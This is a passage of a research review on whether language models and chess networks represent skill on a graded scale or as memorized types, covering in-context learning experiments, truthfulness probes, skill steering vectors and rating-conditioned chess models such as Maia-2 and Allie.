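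When they reduced the number of symbols to two, the general method almost never won, even with 2,048 chains. They attribute this to how easily a network can memorize such simple chains. The closeness of the chains may be a second reason. Two numbers describe a two-symbol chain completely, so if 2,048 chains are spread evenly over the possible values, a new chain will on average lie only about 0.01 from the nearest familiar one. At that spacing, looking up a known chain and estimating a new one give nearly the same predictions, and the same is true of closely spaced skill levels.

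Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tried to predict which method a network would use. They studied regression, a classification task and a task called balls and urns, in which the network sees coloured balls drawn from a hidden urn and predicts the next colour. They treated the network's output as a weighted average of a memorizing predictor and a generalizing one. The log-odds in favour of memorizing are

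γ N<sup>1−α</sup> ΔL − ln 2 · (K<sub>M</sub><sup>β</sup> − K<sub>G</sub><sup>β</sup>)

*N* is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is than the generalizing predictor's on the training data. K<sub>M</sub> and K<sub>G</sub> are the complexities of the memorizing and generalizing predictors, estimated from the compressed size of their code and data. The memorizing predictor has to store every task, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks. Early in training, the second term is larger, which favors the simpler, generalizing predictor. The first term grows with training, so it can later favor the memorizing predictor.

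The formula closely predicted the networks' outputs across settings, including some left out of the fitting, with only the constants α, β and γ fitted to their behaviour. In regression, it explained 97% of the variance on average. Wider networks had a smaller penalty for complexity and memorized more, in agreement with Park and colleagues.

Wurgaft and colleagues dispute one conclusion of the regression study. They found a slow drift toward memorizing in the balls-and-urns task even when the number of tasks was high, whereas Raventós and colleagues had trained their small network four times as long and seen no reversal above the threshold. Gibson, Cui and Reddy suggest how both could be right in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026). They used ten-symbol Markov chains and found evidence for two thresholds in the number of chains. Between the thresholds,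 a network generalizes at first and memorizes later, and the delay grows rapidly as the number of chains approaches the upper threshold. They hypothesize that above the upper threshold the network never memorizes, because it can't reliably store and retrieve the individual chains.

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derived how much data memorizing requires. In their model, each of *D* topics has its own frequencies for *K* words, and the training data contain *N* documents of *T* words each. An ideal learner's remaining loss from not knowing the topics exactly is approximately

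DK / 2NT

The learner therefore needs many more words of training text than there are word frequencies to learn. In one of their experiments, 512 topics with 32 words each gave 16,384 frequencies. By this formula, training on 100 times that many words (12,800 documents of 128 words) leaves an excess loss of about 0.005 per word. The amount of data needed to learn the general method doesn't depend on the number of topics. With enough topics, a network therefore learns the general method first and loses it later. The transformers they trained followed the predicted curve.

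*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) derives a similar contrast mathematically. In that paper, the error on new tasks rises during training with 10 training tasks but falls steadily with 100. Networks don't always end up with one of the two pure methods, though. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a network that settled on a hybrid of memorized knowledge and information from the prompt, and notes that a seemingly stable method may still change with more training.

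### Copying a rate from the prompt

A network can handle intermediate cases without estimating who or what produced the text. To find which connections inside their transformers mattered, Gibson and colleagues replaced the signal along one connection at a time with its average and measured how much the predictions changed. When the network memorized, it combined information from the whole sequence into a representation of the chain, which later layers used to retrieve that chain's table. When it generalized, it found earlier occurrences of the current symbol and counted what had followed them.

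The second mechanism would easily pass an intermediate-level test. If 65% of the answers in a prompt were right, a network that worked this way could reproduce that rate, whatever rates were common in its training data. But a page of correct arithmetic would not lead it to write better essays, because its count applies only to the kind of item counted. A positive intermediate-level result is therefore weak support for the graded-competence explanation without a positive cross-domain result. However, the circuits aren't always so distinct. Gibson and colleagues also found that, in some network designs, the mechanism that represents the whole chain can generalize to new chains.

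### When reliability carries over to a new operator

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, built a dataset in which some sources were more reliable than others. Each line named an agent by a letter and gave an arithmetic operator, two whole numbers and a result. Every operator had two meanings, and the researchers picked one at random as the true one. For example, if an operator's true meaning was addition, applying it to 3 and 2 would give 5, but an agent that falsely believed it meant subtraction would give 1. Reliable agents used the true meaning 80 to 100% of the time, and unreliable agents used it at most 20% of the time.

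The main experiment was a cross-domain test with four operators and seven agents, A to G. The training data showed A, B and C using all four operators, but D, E, F and G using only the first three. D was unreliable on those three, G was reliable, and E and F were mixed. The researchers then measured the answers a four-layer transformer predicted for these four agents on the fourth operator.

In one version of the data, A and B were reliable on every operator and C on none. The transformer then predicted true answers from G and false answers from D, although its training data had no examples of either using the fourth operator. In the other version, A, B and C were each reliable on only two operators, with little overlap, and the transformer's predictions showed no clear pattern. It even predicted false answers from G, apparently because the agent most like G on the other operators was unreliable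 on the fourth.

Reliability therefore carried over only when the training data contained agents who were reliable in every area. This fits a model that sorts agents into reliable and unreliable groups, which is closer to the register explanation. It also fits a model that uses a continuous scale of reliability, because such a scale would not help predict the second dataset. The expected share of true answers rose with the agent's reliability, but a mixture of two groups can also produce a smooth rise in the average. Predictions for the mixed agents E and F varied more between repetitions than those for D and G, as they might if the model sometimes assigned them to one group and sometimes to the other. The design can't distinguish between two groups and a continuous scale, because A, B and C gave the model only the extremes of reliability to learn from.

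Joshi and colleagues also trained linear probes on the network's activations just before it gave an answer. For all four agents, a probe recovered the true answer 92 to 100% of the time and the false answer 79 to 96% of the time. Control probes for the answer to an unrelated operation did much worse, at 45 to 48% and 24 to 25%. The network seems to have computed both answers and then selected one to suit the agent. If language models do the same, a careless prompt could make a model give a worse answer than one it has already worked out.

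The researchers looked for the same transfer in Alpaca, a language model trained to follow instructions. They trained it further on true answers to questions about common misconceptions, then tested it on other, factually unrelated questions. Its share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% when graded by an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% when graded by the researchers. Training on ordinary trivia did not have this effect. But the researchers acknowledge that "no" is often the right answer in that question set, so the model may have partly learned to deny what a question assumes. On a separate set of misconceptions, the share rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

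Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, studied how a network could come to represent truth. They trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The model memorized individual facts within a few training steps. Much later, its activations came to separate true statements from false ones linearly, which improved its predictions of later text. Ordinary prediction can therefore produce a signal of reliability shared by many facts, provided that the network learns the facts first. The experiment distinguished only true from false, so it doesn't show that networks learn degrees of reliability.

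### A hidden number that lies on a line

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (Hong and colleagues, 2025) examines how networks represent both discrete and continuous hidden variables. For the discrete case, the researchers gave Google's language model Gemma-2-27B lists that paired, for example, cities with the capitals of their countries, without naming the countries. They then copied the activations of a few components from a prompt about one country into a prompt about another. In one experiment, this raised the copied country's capital from a rank typically in the hundreds or thousands among the model's predictions to the top ten at least 73% of the time. The method worked even when the first prompt asked for telephone codes instead of capitals, so those components represented the country rather than a finished answer.

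For the continuous case, the researchers trained two-layer transformers from scratch. In one task, the second number in every pair in the prompt was the first plus the same hidden offset, as in 5 and 9 followed by 3 and 7. The researchers averaged the network's activations for each offset and found that the averages lay almost exactly on a straight line, in order of offset size, whether training had used 4, 8 or 16 offsets. When they mixed the activations for the smallest and largest offsets, the network added an intermediate amount in proportion to the mixture. In another task, the network continued a path around a circle of unknown radius. The average activations for different radii lay along a smooth curve, and mixing those for the smallest and largest radii again produced circles of intermediate size.

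These networks learned from a limited set of offsets and radii, yet they arranged those values in order along a line or curve that an experimenter could use like a dial. A similar line for skill in a language model would therefore show that the model orders its skill levels, but not that it learned them from a continuous range. Skill should also be harder to represent in this way. A single pair reveals the offset exactly, but a single program is uncertain evidence of skill, since even an excellent programmer sometimes writes a bug.

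### Tasks outside the training range

The new tasks in the regression experiment came from the same bell-shaped distribution as the training tasks, so success on them is weak evidence about the beyond-range test. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) distinguishes tasks that fall among those seen in training from genuinely new ones. It studies the genuinely new ones by drawing training tasks from only part of the space of possible tasks.

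The evidence is mixed on whether models can succeed at tasks that were absent from their training. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that sufficiently varied training can let a model succeed on tasks that had no chance of appearing in training, and reports matching experiments with transformers such as GPT-2. In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave a GPT-2 model examples of unfamiliar mathematical functions. The model struggled, and behaved as if it were fitting the examples with the kind of function from its training that worked best.

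The difference may depend on whether the new tasks share the form of the old ones. A rule for adding offsets can apply to an offset larger than any in training, but not to multiplication. A chess player stronger than any in the data might differ from the others only in degree, or might use ideas that none of them had.

### Which case web text resembles

The same architecture can memorize a list of sources or learn a general method, depending on how varied the data are, how large the network is and how long it trains. Web text is extremely varied, which favours the general method, but language models are large and train for a long time, which favours memorizing. Raventós and colleagues point out that it isn't clear how to divide web text into tasks, let alone count them.

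The formula from Cagnetta and Christensen still gives a rough way to compare authors with registers. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 million authors wrote 10 trillion tokens of training text, and that each author has characteristic frequencies for 50,000 different tokens. That leaves two tokens for each frequency, far too few to learn the habits of most authors. If the same text falls into 1,000 registers, there are 200,000 tokens for each frequency. Real authors and registers have much more structure than word frequencies, so both ratios should be lower, but the ratio for registers would still be much higher.

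This suggests the mixed picture, in which a language model memorizes the common registers and uses more general methods for the differences between authors within each register. As in the arithmetic experiment, whether one scale covers many registers would then depend on how often the same authors in the training text are good at several things.

The toy settings are also easier than real text in some ways. Most of them give every source an equal share of the data, while a few registers dominate the web. The arithmetic dataset names the agent on every line, so the model can learn each agent's reliability during training without ever inferring it from the quality of the prompt. Its true and false answers are also equally hard to compute, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, but in programming or chess, good work is usually harder to produce than bad work.

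## Chess models that infer a player's strength from the moves

The arithmetic dataset named its agents, but a bare list of chess moves doesn't identify the players, so a predictor has to infer their strength from the moves. Online game records include the players' ratings, and a chess engine (a program far stronger than any human) can check the quality of every move. Researchers can therefore compare the strength a model seems to infer with the player's actual rating, then change that inference and see whether the model's moves get better or worse. However, chess is a single subject, so it can reveal little about whether skill carries over from one subject to another.

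### A network that saw only moves

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two transformers on 16 million games from the chess website Lichess. One had 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the other had 16 layers and 50 million. Their only training task was to predict the next character in games written in standard notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The training text included neither the rules nor the players' ratings.

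The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time. Counting draws as half, it scored 64% against the lowest level of the engine Stockfish, which has a rating of roughly 1300. By the tenth turn, all 100 sampled games had diverged from every game in the training data, so memorized games don't explain these results. A linear probe read the contents of each square from the network's activations with 99.6% accuracy, so the network was tracking the board.

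Karvonen then looked for a representation of the players' skill in the networks. He trained probes on 10,000 games that the networks had not seen and tested them on another 10,000, using activations from turns 25 to 35, since an opening reveals little about a player's strength. The first probe estimated White's rating with an average error of 150 points, compared with 215 points for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

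Most of the games came from players rated between 1550 and 1900, and in such a narrow range even a poor method looks accurate. Karvonen therefore gave the probe the easier task of telling players below 1550 from players above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time on the larger network and 88.6% on the smaller one, compared with 69.3% and 70.2% on untrained versions. The untrained networks probably score this high because random weights scramble the moves without erasing them, so some clues to skill survive. The 21-point gap for the larger network is therefore a better measure of what it learned than its 90.5% accuracy.

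### Adding and subtracting skill

To find out whether the networks used this information, Karvonen built a steering vector. He averaged a network's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 games by weak players, again from turns 25 to 35, and subtracted the weak average from the strong one. This gave a list of 512 numbers, *v*, for each layer. While the network played, he replaced the activations *x* at several layers with

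x + αv

A positive α pushes the network toward strong play and a negative α toward weak play. For the larger network, an α of 0.1 at layers 11 to 15 worked best for raising skill, and −0.1 at layers 1 to 15 worked best for lowering it. If α was too large, the network produced illegal moves and random characters, so Karvonen required more than 98% of moves to be legal.

Each version of the networks played 5,000 games against Stockfish's lowest level. The games began from the normal position in half of the comparisons and after 20 random moves in the other half.

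| Network and starting position | No change | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

By the Elo formula, adding skill in games from the normal starting position raised the larger network's rating by only about 23 points, while subtracting it lowered the rating by about 490. Karvonen suggests there was little room to improve because the average rating in the training games was 1690, already above the network's own ability. Marks and colleagues describe this limit, in which a model cannot simulate a player who is stronger than the model itself.

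After a random opening, adding skill made a much larger difference. Karvonen thinks this is because people who begin with 20 random moves are probably not strong players, so a good predictor should expect more weak moves. When he applied the probe to 4,000 games with random openings, it classified 99.4% of them as low skill. In a later check, Stockfish's level 2 scored 81.2% against level 0 both from the normal start and after 20 random moves, so random openings don't simply even out every game.

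Adding skill restored half of the larger network's lost win rate. In his blog post *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen leaves open whether the networks really do struggle in such unfamiliar positions or a better intervention would recover more.

Some of the networks' ability was therefore present but unused. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, found something similar in Maia-2, a chess model that takes the rating as an input. Probes could read 172 chess concepts from its activations about equally well at every rating. In positions where a low rating made the model blunder and a high one did not, retraining only its output layer raised the share of best moves in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 82.8%. Like the arithmetic network that computed both the true and the false answer, these chess models seem to have more knowledge available than they use when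 they play weakly.

### A dial or a switch

The results fit the graded-competence explanation in one respect. A single direction in the activations made play both better and worse. Karvonen computed it from turns 25 to 35 but reports that it worked throughout the game, so skill in the middle of a game carried over to openings and endgames. But every full game includes all these phases, so memorized registers could link them too.

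Karvonen's vector doesn't show whether the network represents skill as a continuous quantity or only as "strong" and "weak", because subtracting one group's average from another's gives a direction in either case. The 90.5% result has the same limitation. Andreas's encyclopedia experiment succeeded with a similar method in a world that contained only three types of author.

A switch could also produce the rating estimates, although they look more graded. Suppose ratings are spread evenly from 1300 to 2100. Someone who always guesses 1700 will be off by 200 points on average. Someone who knows only which half of the range each player is in can guess 1500 or 1900 and will be off by 100 on average. A single, somewhat unreliable yes-or-no fact about each player could therefore reduce the average error from 215 to 150.

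The larger network's win rate after random openings is harder to reconcile with a simple switch. The probe classified nearly all of these games as low skill, so a network with only two settings should already have been close to the lower one. Yet subtracting the skill vector cut the win rate from 16.7% to 5.9%. The network may have still lower levels, or the subtraction may have damaged it. Even with 98% of moves legal, more than half of all 40-move games would include at least one illegal attempt. Adding a random vector of the same size would show how much of the drop comes from such damage.

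Damage can't explain the improvement from 16.7% to 43.2%, but the vector may represent more than skill. Games between strong players also tend to follow familiar patterns, so adding the vector might have improved the network's moves by shifting it from a register of strange games to one of ordinary games. A vector computed from ordinary weak games and games with random openings could separate the two effects, because it would capture the difference in strangeness with less of a difference in skill.

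### What a graded test would need

A test for a graded scale would use players rated between 1550 and 2050, whom Karvonen left out of his classification task. Researchers could train the probe on the two extremes, then apply it to long games by players at ratings such as 1600 and 1700. If the network represents only two types of player, its estimate for an 1800-rated player should drift toward one extreme or the other as moves accumulate, as in the earlier example with 40% and 90% accuracy. If it represents skill on a graded scale, the estimate should settle in between.

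Researchers could also add the skill vector at many strengths and look at individual moves as well as win rates. Some mistakes are most common among middling players, because beginners don't see the idea behind them and experts see why it fails. A mixture of a weak register and a strong one can't give such a move a higher probability than both registers do. If the move became more likely at a middle setting than at either end, two registers could not explain it, although several closely spaced ones might.

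Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, tested a model that receives the rating as an input at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500. He found that the average depth of the computation behind several tactical moves increased with each increase in rating. Nobody seems to have published a comparably fine sweep, or an independent replication, for Karvonen's skill vector.

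Follow-up work has studied other questions. Mei's *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* examines how such a network computes the positions of the pieces. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) uses Karvonen's larger network as one of several starting points for a system that switches among experts on individual players. This switching is similar to the register idea, but it was designed into the system, so it isn't evidence that ordinary training produces switching.

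### Ratings in the header of a game

Large language models are trained on text that includes chess games, and many games on the web begin with a header giving the players' names and ratings. In September 2023, OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model designed to continue text rather than hold a conversation, and users soon found that it played chess well. Some suspected that it did so because a header in the prompt named Magnus Carlsen, then the world's top-rated player.

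In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) gave the model a header for a game between Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen, with ratings of 2900 and 2800. He wrote that the header mattered "not that much", but he didn't run a controlled comparison. In a more informative experiment, he presented each chess puzzle twice, once with the real game that led to the position and once with a legal but absurd series of moves that reached the same position. The model solved only about half as many puzzles after the absurd moves.

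Carlini suggested that the model might have inferred that the players were weak, or that the strange moves might have confused it about where the pieces were. Karvonen's random openings raise the same question. Adding the skill vector recovered half of the loss in his networks, so confusion about the board probably wasn't the whole cause there. Nobody outside OpenAI could add a vector to GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's activations, so the question remains open for that model.

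In one case Carlini found, the type of game seemed to override the header. After White made the second move of the Bongcloud, a joke opening that brings the king out early, the model answered with the equally bad king move for Black, even though the header named two world champions. Carlini's explanation is that people who play the Bongcloud are usually not playing seriously, and their opponents often join in. A model would predict this reply if it recognised joke games, but not if it only estimated skill. This is only one example, and Carlsen himself has played the Bongcloud, so the model could have estimated the player's skill as high and still predicted a bad move.

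Mathieu Acher, a computer scientist, compared two headers in his 2023 blog post *Debunking the Chessboard*. The original named a world championship match between Carlsen, rated 2885, and Ian Nepomniachtchi, rated 2812. The altered one named an ordinary tournament, with garbled player names and ratings of 2737 and 2612. Counting illegal moves as losses, Acher estimated the model's strength at 1742 with the original header and 1752 with the altered one. He concluded that the header had no significant effect.

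This is weak evidence against a scale of skill. Both headers described players around a thousand points stronger than the model, so a model that read the ratings perfectly would probably have played as well as it could in both cases. A header for players rated 1000 or 1400 would have given a more useful comparison, but Acher didn't try one. He also had only 99 games with the altered header.

### What OpenAI put in the training data

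The training data make even a weak header difficult to interpret. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) disclosed that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games only from players rated 1800 or higher. The paper's examples in the pretraining format are lists of moves without headers. If GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct was trained on similar data, it saw few examples of how a 1200-rated player moves, and perhaps few that linked a stated rating to the quality of play. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't cover GPT-3.5.

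The guess would also change the interpretation of Carlini's puzzles. Absurd moves could indicate a beginner to Karvonen's networks, whose training data included games by weaker players. For a model trained almost entirely on strong players' games, such moves would be unlike anything in the training data, so their unfamiliarity would be a more likely cause of its poor results.

*ChessGPT* (2023) did vary the rating in the prompt, asking its chess-trained language model to choose moves suited to the stated skill level. Changing the rating made only a small difference to the model's scores. The paper suggests that the model had learned an average way of playing and largely ignored the number. The scores measure how well the moves suited the stated level, so they don't directly measure playing strength.

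Other changes to the prompt had much larger effects. *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* (Willison, 2024) summarises experiments by the blogger Dynomight with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model that played badly in the usual chat format. Two changes brought it almost to the level of GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct: including three examples of positions with legal replies, and having the model repeat all the earlier moves before choosing its own. Neither change described the model as a strong player. The examples may have made the task look more like a chess record, while repeating the moves probably helped the model keep track of the board.

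### Newer models and ratings in words

These experiments tested models from 2023 and 2024, and general models have since become much stronger at chess. As late as December 2025, *LLM CHESS* (2025) reported that only one of the models it tested, OpenAI's o3, played better than the average Chess.com member, who is rated about 611. In October 2026, *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) presented a specialised model rated 2697 on the Lichess scale. Its reported leads over the general models Sol and Gemini imply ratings of roughly 2070 and 2200 for those two, though each model played only 32 games. Models at that level have far more room to play below their ability, so a header for weak players would be a more revealing test now than in 2023.

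*CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) is the clearest recent test of requesting a skill level in words. It trained a chess network to follow written descriptions of a playing style. When the prompt asked for queenside castling, the network castled on that side in 97% of the games in which it castled, but "play like an 800 rated player" and "play badly on purpose" had no measurable effect on its strength. Badanin attributes this to the training data, where the descriptions were all based on games by players rated 2200 or higher, so none accompanied weak play.

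Prompts that named particular bad habits did make the network play worse. It played at 1794 without a prompt, at 1637 when told to bring out its queen early and push random pawns, and at 1605 when told to move instantly and ignore every threat. It had learned to connect words with kinds of moves, including kinds that lose games. This amounts to a beyond-range test at the bottom of the scale, and naming a lower level was not enough to get the network there.

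A stated rating may work better when the training data include games at many levels. *UniMaia* (2026) uses prompts that give the players' ratings in ordinary sentences, such as one describing an anonymous player with a certain rating and opening. Badanin says the system can control both playing strength and choice of opening.

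## Chess models that are given the player's rating

Stated ratings had little effect on most of the language models described so far, perhaps because few of their training games linked a rating to the quality of play. Some chess predictors instead receive both players' ratings with every training game. Researchers can then change the rating while keeping the position and the network's weights fixed, and see how the predicted moves change.

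### Three ways to supply a rating

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine separate networks, each modeling one type of player. Each network learned from 12 million Lichess games between players in a single 100-point rating band, the lowest starting at 1100 and the highest at 1900. It was trained to predict the move a person actually made, whether or not it was the best one. Each network was most accurate on players in its own band or slightly above it, where it predicted about 51 to 53% of moves correctly.

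McIlroy-Young and colleagues also tested whether a weakened chess engine would make the same moves as weaker players. Versions of Stockfish that look fewer moves ahead are weaker, but every version they tested matched the moves of 1900-rated players more often than those of 1100-rated players. A program can lose as often as a beginner while making different mistakes, so a useful skill scale must reflect which mistakes people make at each level, as well as how many.

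*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one. It sorts ratings into 11 categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, and stores a vector for each, which training adjusts along with the rest of the network. Tang and colleagues preferred categories to a plain number because players' behaviour doesn't change in proportion to their ratings, and players of similar strength tend to share habits and mistakes.

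Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, used a continuous rating for their model Allie, which they trained on 91 million Lichess games. A separate label for every rating would have left few games per label, and it would have hidden the fact that 1500 and 1505 are almost the same. Allie instead has only two learned vectors, one for a weak player rated 500 and one for a strong player rated 3000. For a player rated *k*, the input is a blend of the two:

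e<sub>k</sub> = γ e<sub>weak</sub> + (1 − γ) e<sub>strong</sub>, where γ = (3000 − k) / 2500

A rating of 1500 gives a γ of 0.6, so the input is 60% of the weak vector plus 40% of the strong one. At 2500, the shares are 20% and 80%. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) use the same method for Maia-3 in *Chessformer*, with the two ends at ratings of 0 and 5000. They point out that the network could represent just as much with a single number as input.

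Blending the vectors differs from averaging the predictions of a weak player and a strong one, because the blended vector passes through the whole network. The network can respond to a 60/40 blend in ways that it wouldn't respond to either vector alone.

Allie and Maia-3 have a continuous scale because their designers gave them one, so it isn't evidence that an ordinary predictor, which has to infer an author's skill from the text, forms such a scale. Karvonen's finding that networks trained without ratings still came to represent skill is better evidence for that. How a network uses the rating is more informative than the scale's existence. It could make little use of the number, as *ChessGPT* seems to have done with ratings in its prompts, reduce it to "weak" and "strong", or adjust its play slightly with each small change in rating.

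### What happens between neighbouring ratings

Tang and colleagues used 100,000 positions to test how consistently each design's predictions change with the rating. The probability of the correct move rose with every rating increase in about 1% of positions for the separate Maia networks and 27% for Maia-2. The predicted move changed only once as the rating rose, from a worse move to the best one, in about 17% of positions for Maia and 22% for Maia-2.

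Much of the gap between 1% and 27% is probably noise from training the Maia networks separately, so the difference between a stock of types and a scale may be less sharp than it looks. McIlroy-Young and colleagues report that the 1100 network chose the same move as the 1300 network 79% of the time, the 1500 network 74%, the 1700 network 69% and the 1900 network 65%. Extending this nearly straight line to a rating difference of zero gives an agreement of only about 84%. Two networks trained on the same band would therefore still disagree on roughly 16% of moves, for reasons unrelated to skill.

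Maia-2 has one set of weights, so it avoids this source of disagreement. When Tang and colleagues changed the rating of the player to move and kept the opponent's rating fixed, the predicted move changed at most 22% of the time, compared with the 35% disagreement between the 1100 and 1900 Maia networks. Registers inside a language model would also share one set of weights, so they could look much smoother than the Maia networks and still be registers.

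The order of Maia-2's rating categories is more informative. The model uses 11 separate vectors, and nothing in its design places 1500 between 1400 and 1600. Yet its predictions differ more as the ratings move further apart, so training must have given neighbouring categories similar effects. *UniMaia* reports the same pattern for ratings in text prompts. Its model receives each rating as a separate symbol, but in sample positions from the opening, middlegame and endgame, the probabilities of the top five moves changed smoothly with the rating.

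A predictor can therefore learn a graded scale from separate labels, provided that neighbouring labels come with similar play. UniMaia's training data included no ratings below 600, however, and when given ratings far below that, the model partly reverted to stronger moves. *UniMaia* attributes this to the chess engine network at the model's core, whose weights stayed fixed during training. With little evidence about very weak players, the model seems to have relied on the strong play that network could already produce.

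Tang and colleagues' figures also bear on the simplest mixture, in which Maia-2 contains one weak type and one strong type, and a higher rating only shifts weight from the first to the second. Under that mixture, every move's probability would change in one direction as the rating rose. The correct move's probability would rise throughout in most positions, because strong players find it more often, but it did so in only 27% of them. This count overstates the evidence against the mixture, because it excludes a position if the probability dips even slightly at any step, and because weak players sometimes find a correct move that stronger players reject. Still, two types are probably too few to describe what Maia-2 learned. A larger number of closely spaced types could fit the same results.

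Learning all levels together also improves prediction. Using the same collection of games as Maia, Maia-2 predicted 52.7% of human moves on average, compared with 51.4% for the best single Maia network. Part of this gain may come from games between unevenly matched players, which Maia's training excluded. But players at different levels choose the same move most of the time, so a network that shares what it learns across levels has more data for each level. The same is true of text wherever good and bad authors agree about most things, which is a reason to expect training to favour shared machinery over separate registers.

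### Playing at a requested level

Predicting the moves of 2500-rated players isn't the same as playing at 2500, so Zhang and colleagues measured playing strength by putting several systems on Lichess. The systems played 7,483 fast games against 2,412 people. The basic version of Allie was given the opponent's rating as its own and sampled each move from its predicted probabilities. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues built a system that used whichever of the nine Maia networks was closest to the players' ratings.

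They reported the results as performance ratings. A performance rating is the average rating of the opponents, plus or minus points that depend on the score. The last column below gives the average gap between a system's performance rating and its opponents' ratings, across the whole range of opponents.

| System | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players | Average gap |
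|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest Maia network | 1251 | 2138 | 146 |
| Allie, blended rating | 1134 | 2136 | 127 |
| Allie, always the likeliest move, rating set to 2500 | 1799 | 2260 | 328 |
| Allie with a fixed amount of search | 1180 | 2318 | 80 |
| Allie with adaptive search | 1196 | 2528 | 49 |

Against the strongest players, the graded model and the literal mixture performed almost identically, at 2136 and 2138. Someone who saw only these results couldn't tell which system had a continuous rating and which had nine fixed types. Both systems were roughly an even match for players below 2100.

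We should expect this wherever the Maia networks cover the range. Their bands are 100 points apart, so the nearest network is at most about 50 points from the requested rating. By the Elo formula, 50 points are worth 0.07 of a point per game, and it would take roughly 200 games at a single rating to distinguish that from luck. A prompting experiment would have the same problem if a language model had many registers of slightly different quality, because measuring average quality at each level would be a poor way to find the gaps between registers.

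Maia and Allie's nearly equal results at 2500 need a different explanation, because Maia's bands stop at 1900. Every stronger opponent faced the 1900 network, while Allie received a rating of 2500 and struggled just as much. The two systems may also have chosen their moves differently. Maia normally plays its most likely move, which avoids many of the occasional mistakes that come from random sampling. If it did so here, a network trained on 1900-rated players could perform above 1900, and the nearly equal results would be partly a coincidence. This would also explain Maia's performance of 1251 against 1100-rated players.

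### Why a setting of 2500 gave a strength of 2136

Allie's rating input worked. Between opponents rated 1100 and opponents rated 2500, the requested rating rose by 1400 points and the basic version's performance rose by about 1000. But at the top of the range, its performance was 364 points below the requested rating.

Random draws account for some of the shortfall. When Zhang and colleagues set the rating to 2500 and had Allie always play its likeliest move, its performance against 2500-rated players rose by 124 points, to 2260. It still lost 75% of its games against players above 2400. (The figure of 1799 against 1100-rated players probably understates this version's strength. It corresponds to a score of about 98%, and at that level a handful of lost games decides the result.)

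Most of the rest seems to come from the lack of calculation. The basic version passes the game through the network once and picks a move, while a strong player works out what might happen next. Zhang and colleagues added Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations. The search used Allie's own predictions to choose which moves to explore and to estimate how promising each resulting position was. With 50 explored continuations per move, performance against 2500-rated players rose to 2318. It rose to 2528 when Zhang and colleagues made the amount of search proportional to the time Allie predicted a person would spend on the move, while keeping the average at 50.

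Search didn't change the network's weights, so the network had already learned enough from human games to support play at 2500. But a single pass didn't turn that knowledge into moves of that strength.

Allie's level of play depended on the rating input as well as on search. With search fixed at 50 continuations per move, Allie performed at 1180 against 1100-rated players and at 2318 against 2500-rated ones. This difference of more than 1100 points must come mainly from the rating input. The search procedure looks for winning moves but penalises departures from the network's predictions of human play, so a low rating still leads it to choose weaker moves.

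That penalty may also explain why search helped Allie but hurt Maia in an earlier experiment. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that exploring even ten continuations made Maia 5 to 10 percentage points worse at predicting human moves. Allie's accuracy rose slightly with search, from 55.7% to 55.9%, with the improvement at ratings of 2300 and above. Strong players calculate more, so some search makes the model more like them.

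The weakness at high ratings also depends on the network. Maia-3 uses no search, yet it predicted 57.1% of moves on the same test set with fewer than a quarter of Allie's parameters. Its largest gains over earlier search-free models, up to 5 percentage points, were in predicting very strong players' moves. Monroe and colleagues argue that a better network helps more with strong players because their moves are more consistent but the reasons for them are harder to learn. They say weak players' moves are simple but erratic, so even a perfect model couldn't predict many more of them.

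How often a model predicts moves correctly is only indirect evidence of how well it plays, because one blunder can lose an otherwise excellent game. But if the pattern in these predictions also holds for writing, a weak model would imitate poor authors about as well as a strong model does and fall short mainly on good ones, so its range of skill would be narrower. An experimenter might then mistake the limit of the network's ability for the quality of the best register it had learned.

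### What a low rating leaves intact

Jiao and colleagues found unused chess knowledge in Maia-2. Their experiments also show how the rating affects the use of that knowledge, which is relevant to whether one input controls one mechanism.

The 172 concepts are yes-or-no facts that a program can check from the board, such as whether an unpinned knight attacks two more valuable pieces or whether a piece on a certain square has more attackers than defenders. The probes averaged about 96% accuracy, and their accuracy on a typical concept varied by only about 0.6 percentage points across the 11 rating categories.

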